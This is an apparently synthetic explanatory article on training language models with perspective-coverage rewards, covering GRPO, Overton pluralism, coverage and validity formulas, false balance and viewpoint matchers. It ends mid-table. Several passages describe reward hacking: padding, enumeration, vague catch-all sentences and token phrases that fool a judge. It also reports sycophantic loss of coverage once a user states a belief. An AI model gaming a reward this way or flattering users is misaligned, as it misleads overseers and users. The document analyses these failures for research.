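# Rewarding language models for covering multiple perspectives

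## What a perspective-coverage reward is

A perspective-coverage reward is a score used to train language models. The score rises as an answer to a contested question represents more of the relevant viewpoints. Developers can use it when they want a model to inform people about a dispute without settling it for them.

A perspective-coverage reward scores a model's answer during training by the share of a list of considerations that the answer contains. The designers write the list, called the reference set, beforehand, and the share is the answer's coverage. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose the reference set for this question has five considerations: pedestrian safety, cleaner air, deliveries to local shops, access for people with limited mobility, and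 the traffic that closures push onto neighbouring streets. An answer that argues for expansion on pedestrian safety alone gets 0.2, while one that includes all five considerations gets 1.0. If the reward instead measured how well an answer argues, the first may well score higher.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one, so the same question can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning uses that variation. Lambert describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model in training, known as the policy, generates answers to a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each answer a number. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable.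 The cycle repeats with the updated policy, often thousands of times. The policy is not given an ideal answer to copy, so if none of the sampled answers mentions people with limited mobility, the reward can't reinforce mentioning them.

"High" and "low" need a point of comparison. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper alternative for training on mathematics problems, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

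advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Four invented answers to the street question show the arithmetic. Their mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Sampled answer | Viewpoints covered, out of five | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for expansion on safety alone | 1 | 0.2 | −1.00 |
| Weighs safety against deliveries | 2 | 0.4 | −0.33 |
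| Weighs clean air against displaced traffic | 2 | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| Sets out all five considerations | 5 | 1.0 | +1.67 |

The update makes the last answer more probable and the other three less probable, even though the middle two each present two sides. In practice the groups are larger (Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question). To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalises drift from a frozen earlier copy of the model.

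Because this procedure gives the whole answer one advantage, it reinforces the filler in a broad answer as strongly as the viewpoints. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If three answers cover four of the five viewpoints and one covers all five, the full answer's advantage is +1.73, slightly more than in the table, although it now leads by only one viewpoint. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division for this reason, though doing so weakens the signal from hard questions on which only one or two samples succeed. Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token of a long, poor answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short answer with the same advantage.

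### Where the score comes from

GRPO works with a number from any source, and for open-ended answers developers have three to choose from.

The most common source of reward for everyday chat is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a game with points, except that developers can shape the reward. Developers don't have to specify what makes an answer good, but they can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects breadth, tone or length.

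A rule-based reward scores responses by explicit criteria. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek trained with one. The reward was the equally weighted sum of two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen them exploited during large-scale training.

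Unlike a mathematics problem, the street question has no answer that a program can check. A coverage reward can still use an explicit rule, such as a fifth of a point for each viewpoint on the list, but a program called the matcher must decide whether a sentence about kerbside parking for disabled drivers expresses the viewpoint about limited mobility. Because people can phrase a viewpoint in many different ways, the matcher is normally a learned model too. So a coverage reward may look like a rule and still contain the kind of component that DeepSeek's developers chose to avoid.

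The remaining source is an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers according to a prompt. The prompt usually contains a rubric, which describes what deserves a high or low mark. A rubric might ask whether the answer presents all major positions fairly. No one then needs to compile a reference set, but the judge decides which positions are major and may decide differently from one answer to the next. A reward still counts as rule-based if a model checks narrow criteria one by one and a fixed formula adds up the results, whereas an LLM judge also does the weighing.

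Developers also combine sources of reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained reasoning with rule-based rewards alone and later added preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety.

### The aim: Overton pluralism

Most work on coverage shares a goal that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) named Overton pluralism. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, which it can do by combining them in a single reply.

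A perspective-coverage reward depends on which answers count as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it but isn't conclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. Designers may add other restrictions, for instance for safety. A correct answer, by contrast, is one that has been conclusively verified or that an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with.

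Because that definition uses "or", it includes widespread beliefs with no evidence behind them and tentative scientific hypotheses that few people have heard of. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window can lead to false balance, in which a weak position appears equal to a strong one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but a reward that only counts viewpoints gives no credit for this.

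The same paper defines two other kinds of pluralism. Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from one specified perspective, such as that of a resident who puts access for people with limited mobility first. Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as people in a given population do, so if half the residents favour broad expansion, about half of the sampled answers do too.

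Sorensen and colleagues also sketched a way to measure Overton pluralism. Researchers could survey people, group the responses into candidate answers, poll again to see which answers pass a threshold of support, and compare a model's reply with the resulting list. The comparison measures coverage and also validity, which is the share of viewpoints in the reply that are on the list. Wu and Bodhwani want the two reported together because a system can appear more pluralistic by generating more views, including ones nobody holds.

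### From side effect to training target

Models became somewhat more Overton-pluralistic before anyone rewarded them for it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared a base version of Meta's Llama 2, trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which Meta had trained further on human preferences. The study used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums, and drew five answers per question. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's. They were also more similar to one another, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a loss of diversity.

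Lake and colleagues found that one long answer from a chat model contained much of the useful content that the base model spread across several short ones. They had GPT-4 label each answer to a controversial question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's were "both". When a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful.

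The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces full coverage. GPT-4 supplied the stance labels and the helpfulness ratings, and the researchers checked its judgments only on a small scale. The label "both" requires only two sides, so an answer to the street question could earn it by weighing safety against deliveries, as the second answer in the table does, while leaving out three other considerations. Answer length also varies among aligned models. Answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2's on the same questions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that Overton pluralism is compatible with standard alignment because longer replies typically share "a few varied perspectives", but a few perspectives don't cover the whole Overton window.

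In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues combined several language models to cover a wider range of perspectives. They fine-tuned six copies of a small Mistral model on news and social media from the left, the centre and the right. Each of these community models comments on a question, and a larger model summarises the comments in one reply. To test the system, the researchers used a dataset of situations that lists the values at stake in each, and a program estimated the percentage of those values that a reply reflected. The system raised that percentage by 68.5% on average. Instructing a model to reflect diverse values gave unstable gains and often produced a stiff template of the form "on one hand, on the other, therefore".

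Here coverage was only a test score, not a reward. The larger model's parameters were not updated, so it did not learn to cover more perspectives and needed the six helpers' comments for every reply. A perspective missing from all six comments could appear in the reply only if the larger model supplied it itself.

Both studies and the models they used are now dated. Direct reward training began in 2026, when Fu, Son and Bogunovic made coverage of a reference set the main part of a GRPO reward in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They say they were the first to do this. The literature is still small. Of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria by mid-October 2026, four concern Overton pluralism.

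### What the reward credits, and how it goes wrong

So far "more pluralistic" has meant "with more viewpoints". A reward can also credit how fairly an answer treats the viewpoints it includes, and an answer can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an answer to the street question might spend four paragraphs on pedestrian safety and one sentence on the other four considerations, and its coverage would still be 1.0. An answer that treats safety and deliveries carefully and fairly but omits the rest has a coverage of only 0.4.

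Fairness needs its own standard, and the choice is not obvious. Giving every viewpoint equal space favours positions that few people hold, while giving space in proportion to support can make them easy to miss. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that developers of systems that combine several perspectives have to say whether the goal is to estimate how common each view is, give each view the same visibility, or help minority views.

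Training raises the reward, however it is defined, but the reward is only a proxy for a better answer. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend this. If padded answers happen to score above their group's average, GRPO makes padding more probable.

On the street question, a policy could learn to exploit the reward in several ways. It could list twenty considerations in a clause each, called enumeration, since plain coverage has no penalty for entries outside the reference set. It could write one sentence about "social, economic and environmental concerns" that a lenient matcher credits to three viewpoints. With an LLM judge, adding phrases like "some people disagree" might pass for balance. Answers could also get longer, because more text gives the matcher more chances to find a match. Fu and colleagues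 saw answers keep lengthening in one of their own training runs and called it reward hacking.

Longer answers alone do not prove that a model is hacking the reward, because covering five considerations takes more room than covering one. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton pluralism requires long-form answers. To tell hacking from improvement, researchers need a measure that was not used in training, such as the judgment of people who hold the viewpoints in question.

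## What coverage formulas reward in theory

Some of the weaknesses of a coverage reward follow from its arithmetic, so designers can find them before they train anything. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned Overton pluralism into a formula, with the window of reasonable answers as the reference set:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints in the window

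A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over many questions. A viewpoint counts as fully covered if most of the people who hold it feel that the reply represents them, and as not covered otherwise. The researchers tested this by surveying participants.

### Equal weights and prevalence weights

In this formula every viewpoint in the window counts the same, however few people hold it. That can be impractical when a question has a long tail of rare views, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also defined a weighted version:

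weighted coverage = sum of the population shares of the covered viewpoints

One study uses the example of whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Its participants held six viewpoints on this question. Suppose a reply represents only two of them, the view that laws should be stricter to reduce violence (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position that accepts regulation but affirms Second Amendment rights (about 5%). The reply's coverage is 2/6, or about 0.33. Its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66.

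With equal weights, adding either of these viewpoints raises a model's score by 0.17, and adding all four missing ones raises it by 0.67. With prevalence weights, the four missing views together add only 0.34, and the majority view adds twelve times as much as the mixed one. A model with room for one viewpoint therefore scores highest under prevalence weights by choosing the most popular. Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated scores for such replies across their 60 questions. Covering one viewpoint per question earns an average of 0.169 with equal weights, while covering only the largest earns 0.524 with prevalence weights, over half the maximum score.

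The weights matter less under GRPO than one would expect from these numbers. Suppose four sampled replies all represent the 61% view and one of them adds the 5% view. The fuller reply has the same advantage, +1.73, with either set of weights, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. Prevalence weights change the training signal mainly when some sampled replies include one viewpoint and others include a different one instead. GRPO magnifies a small reward difference just as much when the matcher has wrongly credited a reply with a rare viewpoint.

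Designers can also balance the score by side. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of 50 clinical dilemmas with two options each, gave each option half of the score, regardless of how many values favoured it. In the street example, two considerations favour expansion (safety and cleaner air) and three count against it. A reply with only the three objections scores 0.6 when all five considerations have equal weight and 0.5 when the score is balanced by side.

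Equal weights also make the score depend on how the designers divide up the list of perspectives. Wu and Bodhwani point out that in systems that combine several perspectives, splitting one into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, if the designers of a reference set split pedestrian safety into the safety of children and the safety of older people, safety goes from a fifth of the score to a third. Prevalence weights resist this as long as the original supporters are divided between the two halves.

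There may be no natural size for the items that a coverage formula counts. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measures coverage of human reviews both by single aspects and by perspectives, which are recurring combinations of aspects. A text could mention every aspect and still not match any reviewer's combination.

### Coverage against validity

Whichever weights the designers choose, an extra viewpoint can raise coverage but can't lower it. This is why Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that are on the reference list. In information retrieval, coverage is called recall and validity is called precision. Coverage divides the number of matched viewpoints by a total set before the model writes anything, while validity divides it by a total that grows with each viewpoint the answer adds. For example, in an invented case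 with six reference viewpoints, answer A is selective and answer B lists everything that might be relevant.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints listed | 5 | 15 |
| Reference viewpoints matched, out of six | 4 | 6 |
| Coverage | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Validity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.73 | 0.57 |

A reward for coverage alone reinforces B, even though nine of its fifteen items are not on the list. The harmonic mean of the two scores (twice their product divided by their sum) reverses the ranking because it stays close to the lower score. Multiplying the two scores has a similar effect.

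A plain average of validity and coverage penalizes a low score on either one less than a harmonic mean does. An answer with one safe viewpoint has a validity of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.17, so it averages 0.58. An answer that lists eight viewpoints and matches four has a validity of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.67, so it also averages 0.58, though it is far more informative. The harmonic mean gives the first answer 0.29 and the second 0.57.

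Designers who care more about breadth can use a weighted harmonic mean, the F-beta score, in which a beta above 1 gives coverage more weight than validity. In the invented case, B scores higher than A once beta passes about 1.6. So a formula that includes validity can still reward enumeration if the designers give validity too little weight.

Training results from a related task are consistent with the arithmetic. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of a medical rubric's items its answers satisfied. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision, the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. The answers also became almost four times as long.

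Repetition can also inflate validity. Suppose answer B adds ten restatements of the safety argument, and the matcher accepts each one as valid. Validity rises from 6/15 to 16/25, or 0.64, and the harmonic mean rises to 0.78, higher than answer A's. Wu and Bodhwani recommend removing duplicates before counting. Ryu and colleagues instead divide the credit for each rubric item among the sentences that address it. If ten sentences address the same item, each gets a tenth of the credit, and a sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary.

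A validity penalty can also punish genuine views that are missing from the list. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared sets of model responses with human ones on creative tasks. Coverage was the share of human responses close in meaning to some model response, and the counterpart to validity was the share of model responses close to some human one. On a task of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, more random sampling raised the models' average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 and lowered validity from 0.97 to 0.92. A second group of people scored 0.89 for coverage and 0.90 for validity. About a tenth of their responses therefore fell outside the region defined by other people's responses, so a model with perfect validity would be more conventional than people by this measure. The size of that share partly reflects how narrowly the researchers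 drew the region.

### When another item pays

The trade-off between the two measures implies a rule for when a model should stop listing. The rule is the author's own derivation, not a published result. Suppose the reference set has m viewpoints worth 1/m each, every unmatched item costs c, and the next item has probability p of matching a viewpoint that the answer doesn't yet cover. The expected gain from adding the item is:

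p × (1/m) − (1 − p) × c

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so listing another item raises the expected reward as long as p/m is greater than roughly c. With six viewpoints and a penalty of 0.02, the item's chance of a new match must be above about 11%. With c = 0, any chance above zero is enough.

A fixed penalty per item is harshest on the questions with the most viewpoints, where breadth matters most. With twenty reference viewpoints instead of six, each viewpoint is worth less, so a penalty of 0.02 discourages any item with less than a 29% chance of a new match. Making the penalty inversely proportional to the number of reference viewpoints would remove this problem.

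The harmonic mean implies a stopping rule, again by the author's own derivation. If an answer lists n items and matches k of the m viewpoints, its harmonic mean is 2k/(m + n). Adding an item raises the expected score only if p, the item's chance of matching a new viewpoint, is greater than half the current score. Answer A, at 0.73, should therefore add only items with more than a 36% chance of a new match. If an answer has matched nothing, its score is zero, so any item with some chance of a match raises the expected score.

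Both rules assume a perfect matcher. Suppose three of the six viewpoints are still uncovered and the matcher has a 5% chance of wrongly matching an irrelevant sentence to each of them. The sentence then adds 0.025 to coverage on average, and including it raises the expected reward unless the penalty for it is above about 0.03. The rules also assume that each match adds the same amount. The reward Fu and colleagues used in training rises in steps, so a new match may add nothing until the answer reaches the next step.

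Experiments on other tasks show the effect of the penalty's size. *A²Search* (2025) describes a model trained on questions that can have several correct answers, with a setting that controls how strongly the reward depends on the harmonic mean. At 0.2, the number of answers rose rapidly, and at 0.4 it settled at a moderate level. At 0.8, the setting pushed the model towards a single answer, partly because more than half of the training questions had only one. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), Dariani, Wu and colleagues trained models to choose among chemistry tools, and also used the harmonic mean to discourage calling every tool available.

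### What the scores leave out

All of these formulas add up yes-or-no decisions about whether an answer contains a viewpoint, so a change to the answer affects the score only if it changes one of those decisions.

Accuracy is one example. An answer to the street question might say that disabled drivers "just want to park wherever they like". A lenient matcher could count this as covering the viewpoint about limited mobility, although few of those drivers would recognise it as their argument. Under the definition used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the people who hold a view decide whether the answer represents it, which guards against caricature. An automatic matcher does the same only if it reproduces their judgment.

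Coverage formulas don't reward depth either. In the clinical study, models mentioned most of the values on each side, and their coverage averaged 0.86. A second score, which replaced the yes-or-no decision with the proportion of sentences about each value, averaged 0.61. The two scales differ, so the gap isn't a direct measure of neglect. The models also had to recommend one option, which is a reason to spend longer on the values that support it.

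Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, studied the space, order and commitment given to arguments in 6,645 answers from eight models to 28 debate questions. For each question, a professional debater had listed key points for both sides. An LLM judge decided whether an answer asserted a key point, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Their coverage measure counts only asserted points. A matcher that accepts any mention would give full marks to an answer that raises every opposing argument only to dismiss it.

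Coverage rose with the word limit, though no model averaged more than 58.4%. Each key point's share of the text fell from 12–20% under a 50-word limit to 4–6% under a 1,000-word limit, but the answers were also much longer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages work out at about six words per key point under the short limit and 35 under the long one, so a falling share of the text doesn't show that an answer treats its arguments more superficially.

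Two answers can have the same coverage but differ in the order and tone of their arguments, both of which showed a political pattern. On social questions, 62.5% of answers opened with an argument from the libertarian side. Answers dismissed their opening argument 9.6% of the time when it came from the authoritarian side, compared with 2.0% when it came from the libertarian side. On economic questions, 57.3% of answers opened with an argument from the left, although only nine topics were economic.

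### False balance

The formulas also give credit for every view in the reference set, whether or not it belongs there. Suppose a reference set on the causes of global warming has two entries, human emissions and a natural cycle. An answer that explains the scientific consensus gets a coverage score of 0.5. An answer that also presents the natural cycle as a serious alternative gets 1.0, and it gets a perfect validity score because both views are in the reference set. Training on these scores would reinforce the second answer, even though it is worse.

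Coverage rewards face a false-balance objection. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), false balance often comes from the sound journalistic habit of presenting both sides, which suits opinions but not checkable facts. Adding a correction may not solve the problem, because research cited in the same work shows that false claims can sway an audience even when fact-checked.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with sceptical questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and the models did not retreat from the consensus into false balance. A coverage reward with a bad list of perspectives could teach models false balance that they wouldn't necessarily show otherwise.

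The usual reply is that the Overton window contains only reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues define Overton pluralism for questions that have no established correct answer, which excludes questions such as what causes global warming. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions about competing values that factual recall can't settle. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest listing unreasonable answers and checking whether a model's response contains any. A reward could then deduct points for them.

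The reply is right that the arithmetic doesn't require a designer to list discredited views, but whoever writes the list still has to make the hardest decisions. Questions about values also involve factual claims. The most common viewpoint in the gun-control example, that stricter laws would reduce violence, is partly a prediction about what laws do. If the evidence came to weigh against such a prediction, the list's writer would have to decide whether to keep the viewpoint, keep it with a different justification, or remove it.

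Asking the public doesn't settle this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues identified viewpoints by having participants vote on one another's statements, then grouping people who voted alike. The votes show which statements people agree with, but not whether the evidence supports them. The results also depend on who takes part, and all the participants lived in the United States.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that Overton pluralism "treats plurality as a problem of listing" and leaves open what counts as reasonable, and for whom. Lists also go out of date as new viewpoints emerge. They propose that models reason from social roles, such as clinician, administrator and patient advocate, and treat harmful views as risks or objections instead of as equal positions. Someone must still choose the roles and decide which views are harmful, and Ratto and colleagues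 accept that choosing roles is a governance decision.

Wu and Bodhwani note that the target depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and how the designers handled disagreement among those judges. If the target includes an unreasonable view, training rewards the model for covering it. A reasonable view left out of the target earns no credit and, under a validity penalty, lowers the score of any answer that includes it.

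## Tests of methods that detect viewpoints in an answer

Coverage formulas assume that the reference set lists the right viewpoints and that the matcher can find them in an answer. Researchers can test either assumption before they train a model, using cases where they already know the right result.

### A reference set written by GPT-4

The reference set that Fu and colleagues used for training derives from ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). They started with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an AI system for moral judgments, and filtered them down to 31,000. Most are everyday dilemmas, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, explained each one, and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing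 it or depending on context. The dataset has 218,000 of these entries, about seven per situation.

In a later check of 10% of the entries, all three annotators approved 91% of the sample. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to add anything that was missing, and they made suggestions only 0.35% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the approval rate, because workers may have left the field blank out of haste. In another study, 613 annotators from varied social groups judged 683 entries, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups.

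Fu and colleagues call the entries "human reference perspectives", but GPT-4 wrote them and people then reviewed some of them. This kind of review catches bad entries more reliably than missing ones, so a consideration that GPT-4 omitted is probably missing from the reference set.

To use ValuePrism for training, Fu and colleagues gathered the entries for each situation into a row and rewrote each entry as a sentence beginning "In the perspective of". The resulting dataset, OP-V1, was repetitive because the same idea can appear as a value, a right and a duty. In one row, several entries with different legal and moral labels all said that the action violated someone's property rights. Weighting the entries in such a row equally counts one argument several times.

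OP-V2 is the cleaned version. A small, fast model compared the explanations within each row and flagged any pair with a similarity above 0.65. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged each flagged pair three times, and the researchers deleted one of the pair if at least two of the three verdicts were "same meaning". Of the 31,028 rows, 16,123 contained at least one repeat. After the deletions, the researchers discarded the 247 rows with only one or two viewpoints. Qwen3-14B wrote new viewpoints to bring each of the 3,284 rows with three or four up to five, and people reviewed and lightly edited the new ones.

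After filtering, the share of rows without any redundancy rose from 48.0% to 90.8%. However, Fu and colleagues measured this with much the same combination of similarity model and language model that they used for filtering, so the measurement would also miss repeats that the filter tends to miss. They separately checked the language model, Qwen3-14B, on 100 pairs that they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with their labels about 90% of the time.

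### Reference sets taken from real discussions

The alternative is to start from what people have written. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, using an evaluation method called PluralEval and a dataset called WildSCOPE. The dataset contains about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities, which discuss economics, politics, and whether someone has behaved badly. PluralEval splits each comment into atomic claims, which each express a single opinion, groups claims with the same meaning, and summarises each group as one viewpoint. These summaries form the thread's reference set.

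Atomic claims help because one comment often contains several opinions, and a model's answer may share only one of them. Grouping the claims still requires deciding when two of them are the same. Annotators preferred Mundada and colleagues' groups to those of another language-model method 65.5% of the time, but this comparison doesn't measure how many duplicates remain.

Mundada and colleagues' main finding concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They asked models to list a given number of possible opinions about a situation in a single reply. When the request also revealed what the user believed, the replies covered fewer of the crowd's viewpoints, and coverage of opposing views fell most. Revealing a belief also distorted the models' judgments of how popular opinions were. In one check, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time after a neutral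 request and 71.2% after one that stated a belief.

The situations in OP-V2 are mostly topics with no opinion attached. A model trained on them could learn to cover five viewpoints on whether to expand car-free streets and still drop two of them for a user who says the closures are ruining the neighbourhood. Designers of a coverage reward could add stated beliefs to some of the training questions and keep the same reference set.

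Real discussions also have gaps. A peer reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. Another reviewer objected that Mundada and colleagues had not shown that people see more pluralism in answers with higher scores. They replied that an annotator would have to know all of the crowd's viewpoints to judge this, which is hard to arrange.

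Automatic grouping can also remove rare views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* describes a reference set built from 1,000 reviews per book. A program groups similar sentences and excludes those that fit no group, so a point that only one reviewer makes can be lost before coverage is measured. Even among the points that remained, the models' reviews underrepresented the rarer ones.

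Wu and Bodhwani conclude that a benchmark can measure coverage only of viewpoints that its collection process makes observable. They therefore want the makers of reference sets to name the population that the viewpoints came from. For ValuePrism, that would be "GPT-4", and for WildSCOPE, "people who commented in three Reddit communities".

### Three kinds of matcher

To find reference viewpoints in an answer, most matchers use sentence embeddings, an entailment model or an LLM judge.

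A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a sentence. The model's training places sentences with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two vectors and a · b is their dot product. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the result reaches a chosen threshold, the matcher counts the two sentences as expressing the same viewpoint.

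General-purpose embeddings respond strongly to topic. "Car-free streets will bring customers to local shops" and "Car-free streets will drive customers away from local shops" share most of their words but make opposite claims. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) identifies pairs like this as the main difficulty in searching for arguments on one side of a debate. If a coverage reward treated such a pair as a match, it would credit an answer with an objection that the answer never raised, and a one-sided answer could look balanced.

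Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their embedding model on 15,328 triplets to make it better at telling viewpoints apart. Each triplet has an anchor sentence, a sentence that repeats the anchor's viewpoint, and a sentence on the same question that expresses a different viewpoint. Training moves the repeat's embedding closer to the anchor's and the other sentence's embedding further away. A language model had labelled which sentences were repeats, so the embedding model learned from that model's judgments, including its mistakes.

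An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely the second is to follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither. To detect viewpoints, researchers use the answer as the first text and a reference viewpoint as the second. For example, "Disabled drivers could no longer park near the clinic" entails "car-free streets can reduce access for people with limited mobility", although the two share few words. In principle, the model can also distinguish the two claims about shops, since one contradicts the other.

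Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap suggested using entailment to measure Overton pluralism, and *Modular Pluralism* did so. To calculate coverage, it used an entailment model to check each reply for values from ValuePrism. Five human annotators also compared replies directly and more often judged the multi-model system's replies to be more pluralistic, which matched the entailment scores. The annotators' agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

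The score depends heavily on which entailment model produces it, so scores from different entailment models should not be compared. Fu and colleagues scored one of their trained models with three entailment models. On questions with five reference viewpoints, the average entailment probabilities were 43%, 55% and 72%. Their trained models beat prompted versions of the same models under all three. But on questions with ten viewpoints, a trained model with three billion parameters led the *Modular Pluralism* system by five percentage points under the main entailment model and trailed it by 0.2 points under another.

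An LLM judge can do the same job from a prompt. Fu and colleagues gave theirs the question, a numbered list of reference viewpoints and the answer, and asked for the numbers of the viewpoints that the answer represents, whether explicitly or through "implied reasoning". A judge can take the whole answer into account, which helps when a viewpoint is spread over several sentences. An instruction to accept implied viewpoints also invites leniency. (Other judges predict how well represented a particular person would feel, which is a different task.)

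Mundada and colleagues checked the LLM judge in PluralEval and found it lenient. Two annotators reviewed 100 of its decisions, balanced between acceptances and rejections, and agreed with it 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge had accepted an opinion as a match when it was on the same topic but subtly different. If the decisions were split evenly, between a fifth and two-fifths of the accepted matches were wrong.

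Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons, because the judge is equally lenient towards every model. A similar argument applies to training, up to a point. Under GRPO, a viewpoint that the matcher wrongly credits to every answer in a group cancels out. But errors usually depend on wording, which varies within a group, so training can reinforce phrases that get undeserved credit.

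### Pairing viewpoints one to one

Similarity scores alone don't settle which viewpoints an answer covers, because one sentence can resemble several references and several sentences can resemble the same one. A simple method assigns each viewpoint in the answer to its most similar reference. Fu and colleagues found that this often linked several sentences to one reference, partly because the references borrow words from the question and begin in similar ways. They replaced it with a procedure that they call mutual-best greedy matching:

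1. Replace frequent words from the question with placeholders, so that two sentences don't seem alike just because both mention car-free streets.
2. Calculate the similarity between every viewpoint in the answer and every reference viewpoint.
3. Discard all pairs below the threshold, which is 0.70 in the final version.
4. Accept the pair with the highest remaining score, provided that neither viewpoint has a better partner left.
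5. Remove both viewpoints from the table and go back to step 4, until no pairs remain.

The references in the accepted pairs count as covered. The condition in step 4 never excludes a pair, because the highest score in the table is also the highest in its row and column. The procedure is therefore ordinary greedy matching with a threshold.

Pairing one to one prevents a sentence about "social, economic and environmental concerns" from earning credit for three viewpoints. The greedy order has a drawback, however, as an invented example shows. Sentence A in an answer says that disabled residents and delivery drivers would both lose access to the kerb, and sentence B says that disabled drivers could no longer park near the clinic. The reference set has two viewpoints.

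| | Reference 1: limited mobility | Reference 2: deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Sentence B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Greedy matching starts with the highest score, 0.90, and pairs sentence A with limited mobility. That leaves sentence B and deliveries, whose score of 0.20 is below the threshold, so there is only one pair and coverage is 0.5. An optimal assignment uses the whole table. It pairs sentence A with deliveries and sentence B with limited mobility, both at 0.85, which gives two pairs and a coverage of 1.0.

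Greedy matching never finds more pairs than an optimal assignment, and it always finds at least half as many, because each accepted pair can block at most two others. The error is therefore an undercount. In a reward, it would mostly penalise answers whose sentences connect several viewpoints and favour answers that give each viewpoint its own narrow sentence. Designers can easily avoid this problem, because standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the optimal assignment quickly for tables of this size. Even an optimal assignment would credit sentence A with only one viewpoint if it stood alone.

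### How well matchers recognise paraphrases

Fu and colleagues tested their matcher on questions for which they knew the correct pairs. They sampled 100 situations from OP-V2 with at least five reference viewpoints each, picked between one and five of those viewpoints, and paraphrased them by hand. The task was to match each paraphrase to its reference. In a second set of tasks, they fixed the number of references at three and supplied three, four or five sentences, three of which were paraphrases. A method got credit for a question only if it identified every reference correctly.

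| Method | One to five sentences, at least five references | Three to five sentences, three references | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.610 | 0.067 | 0.406 |
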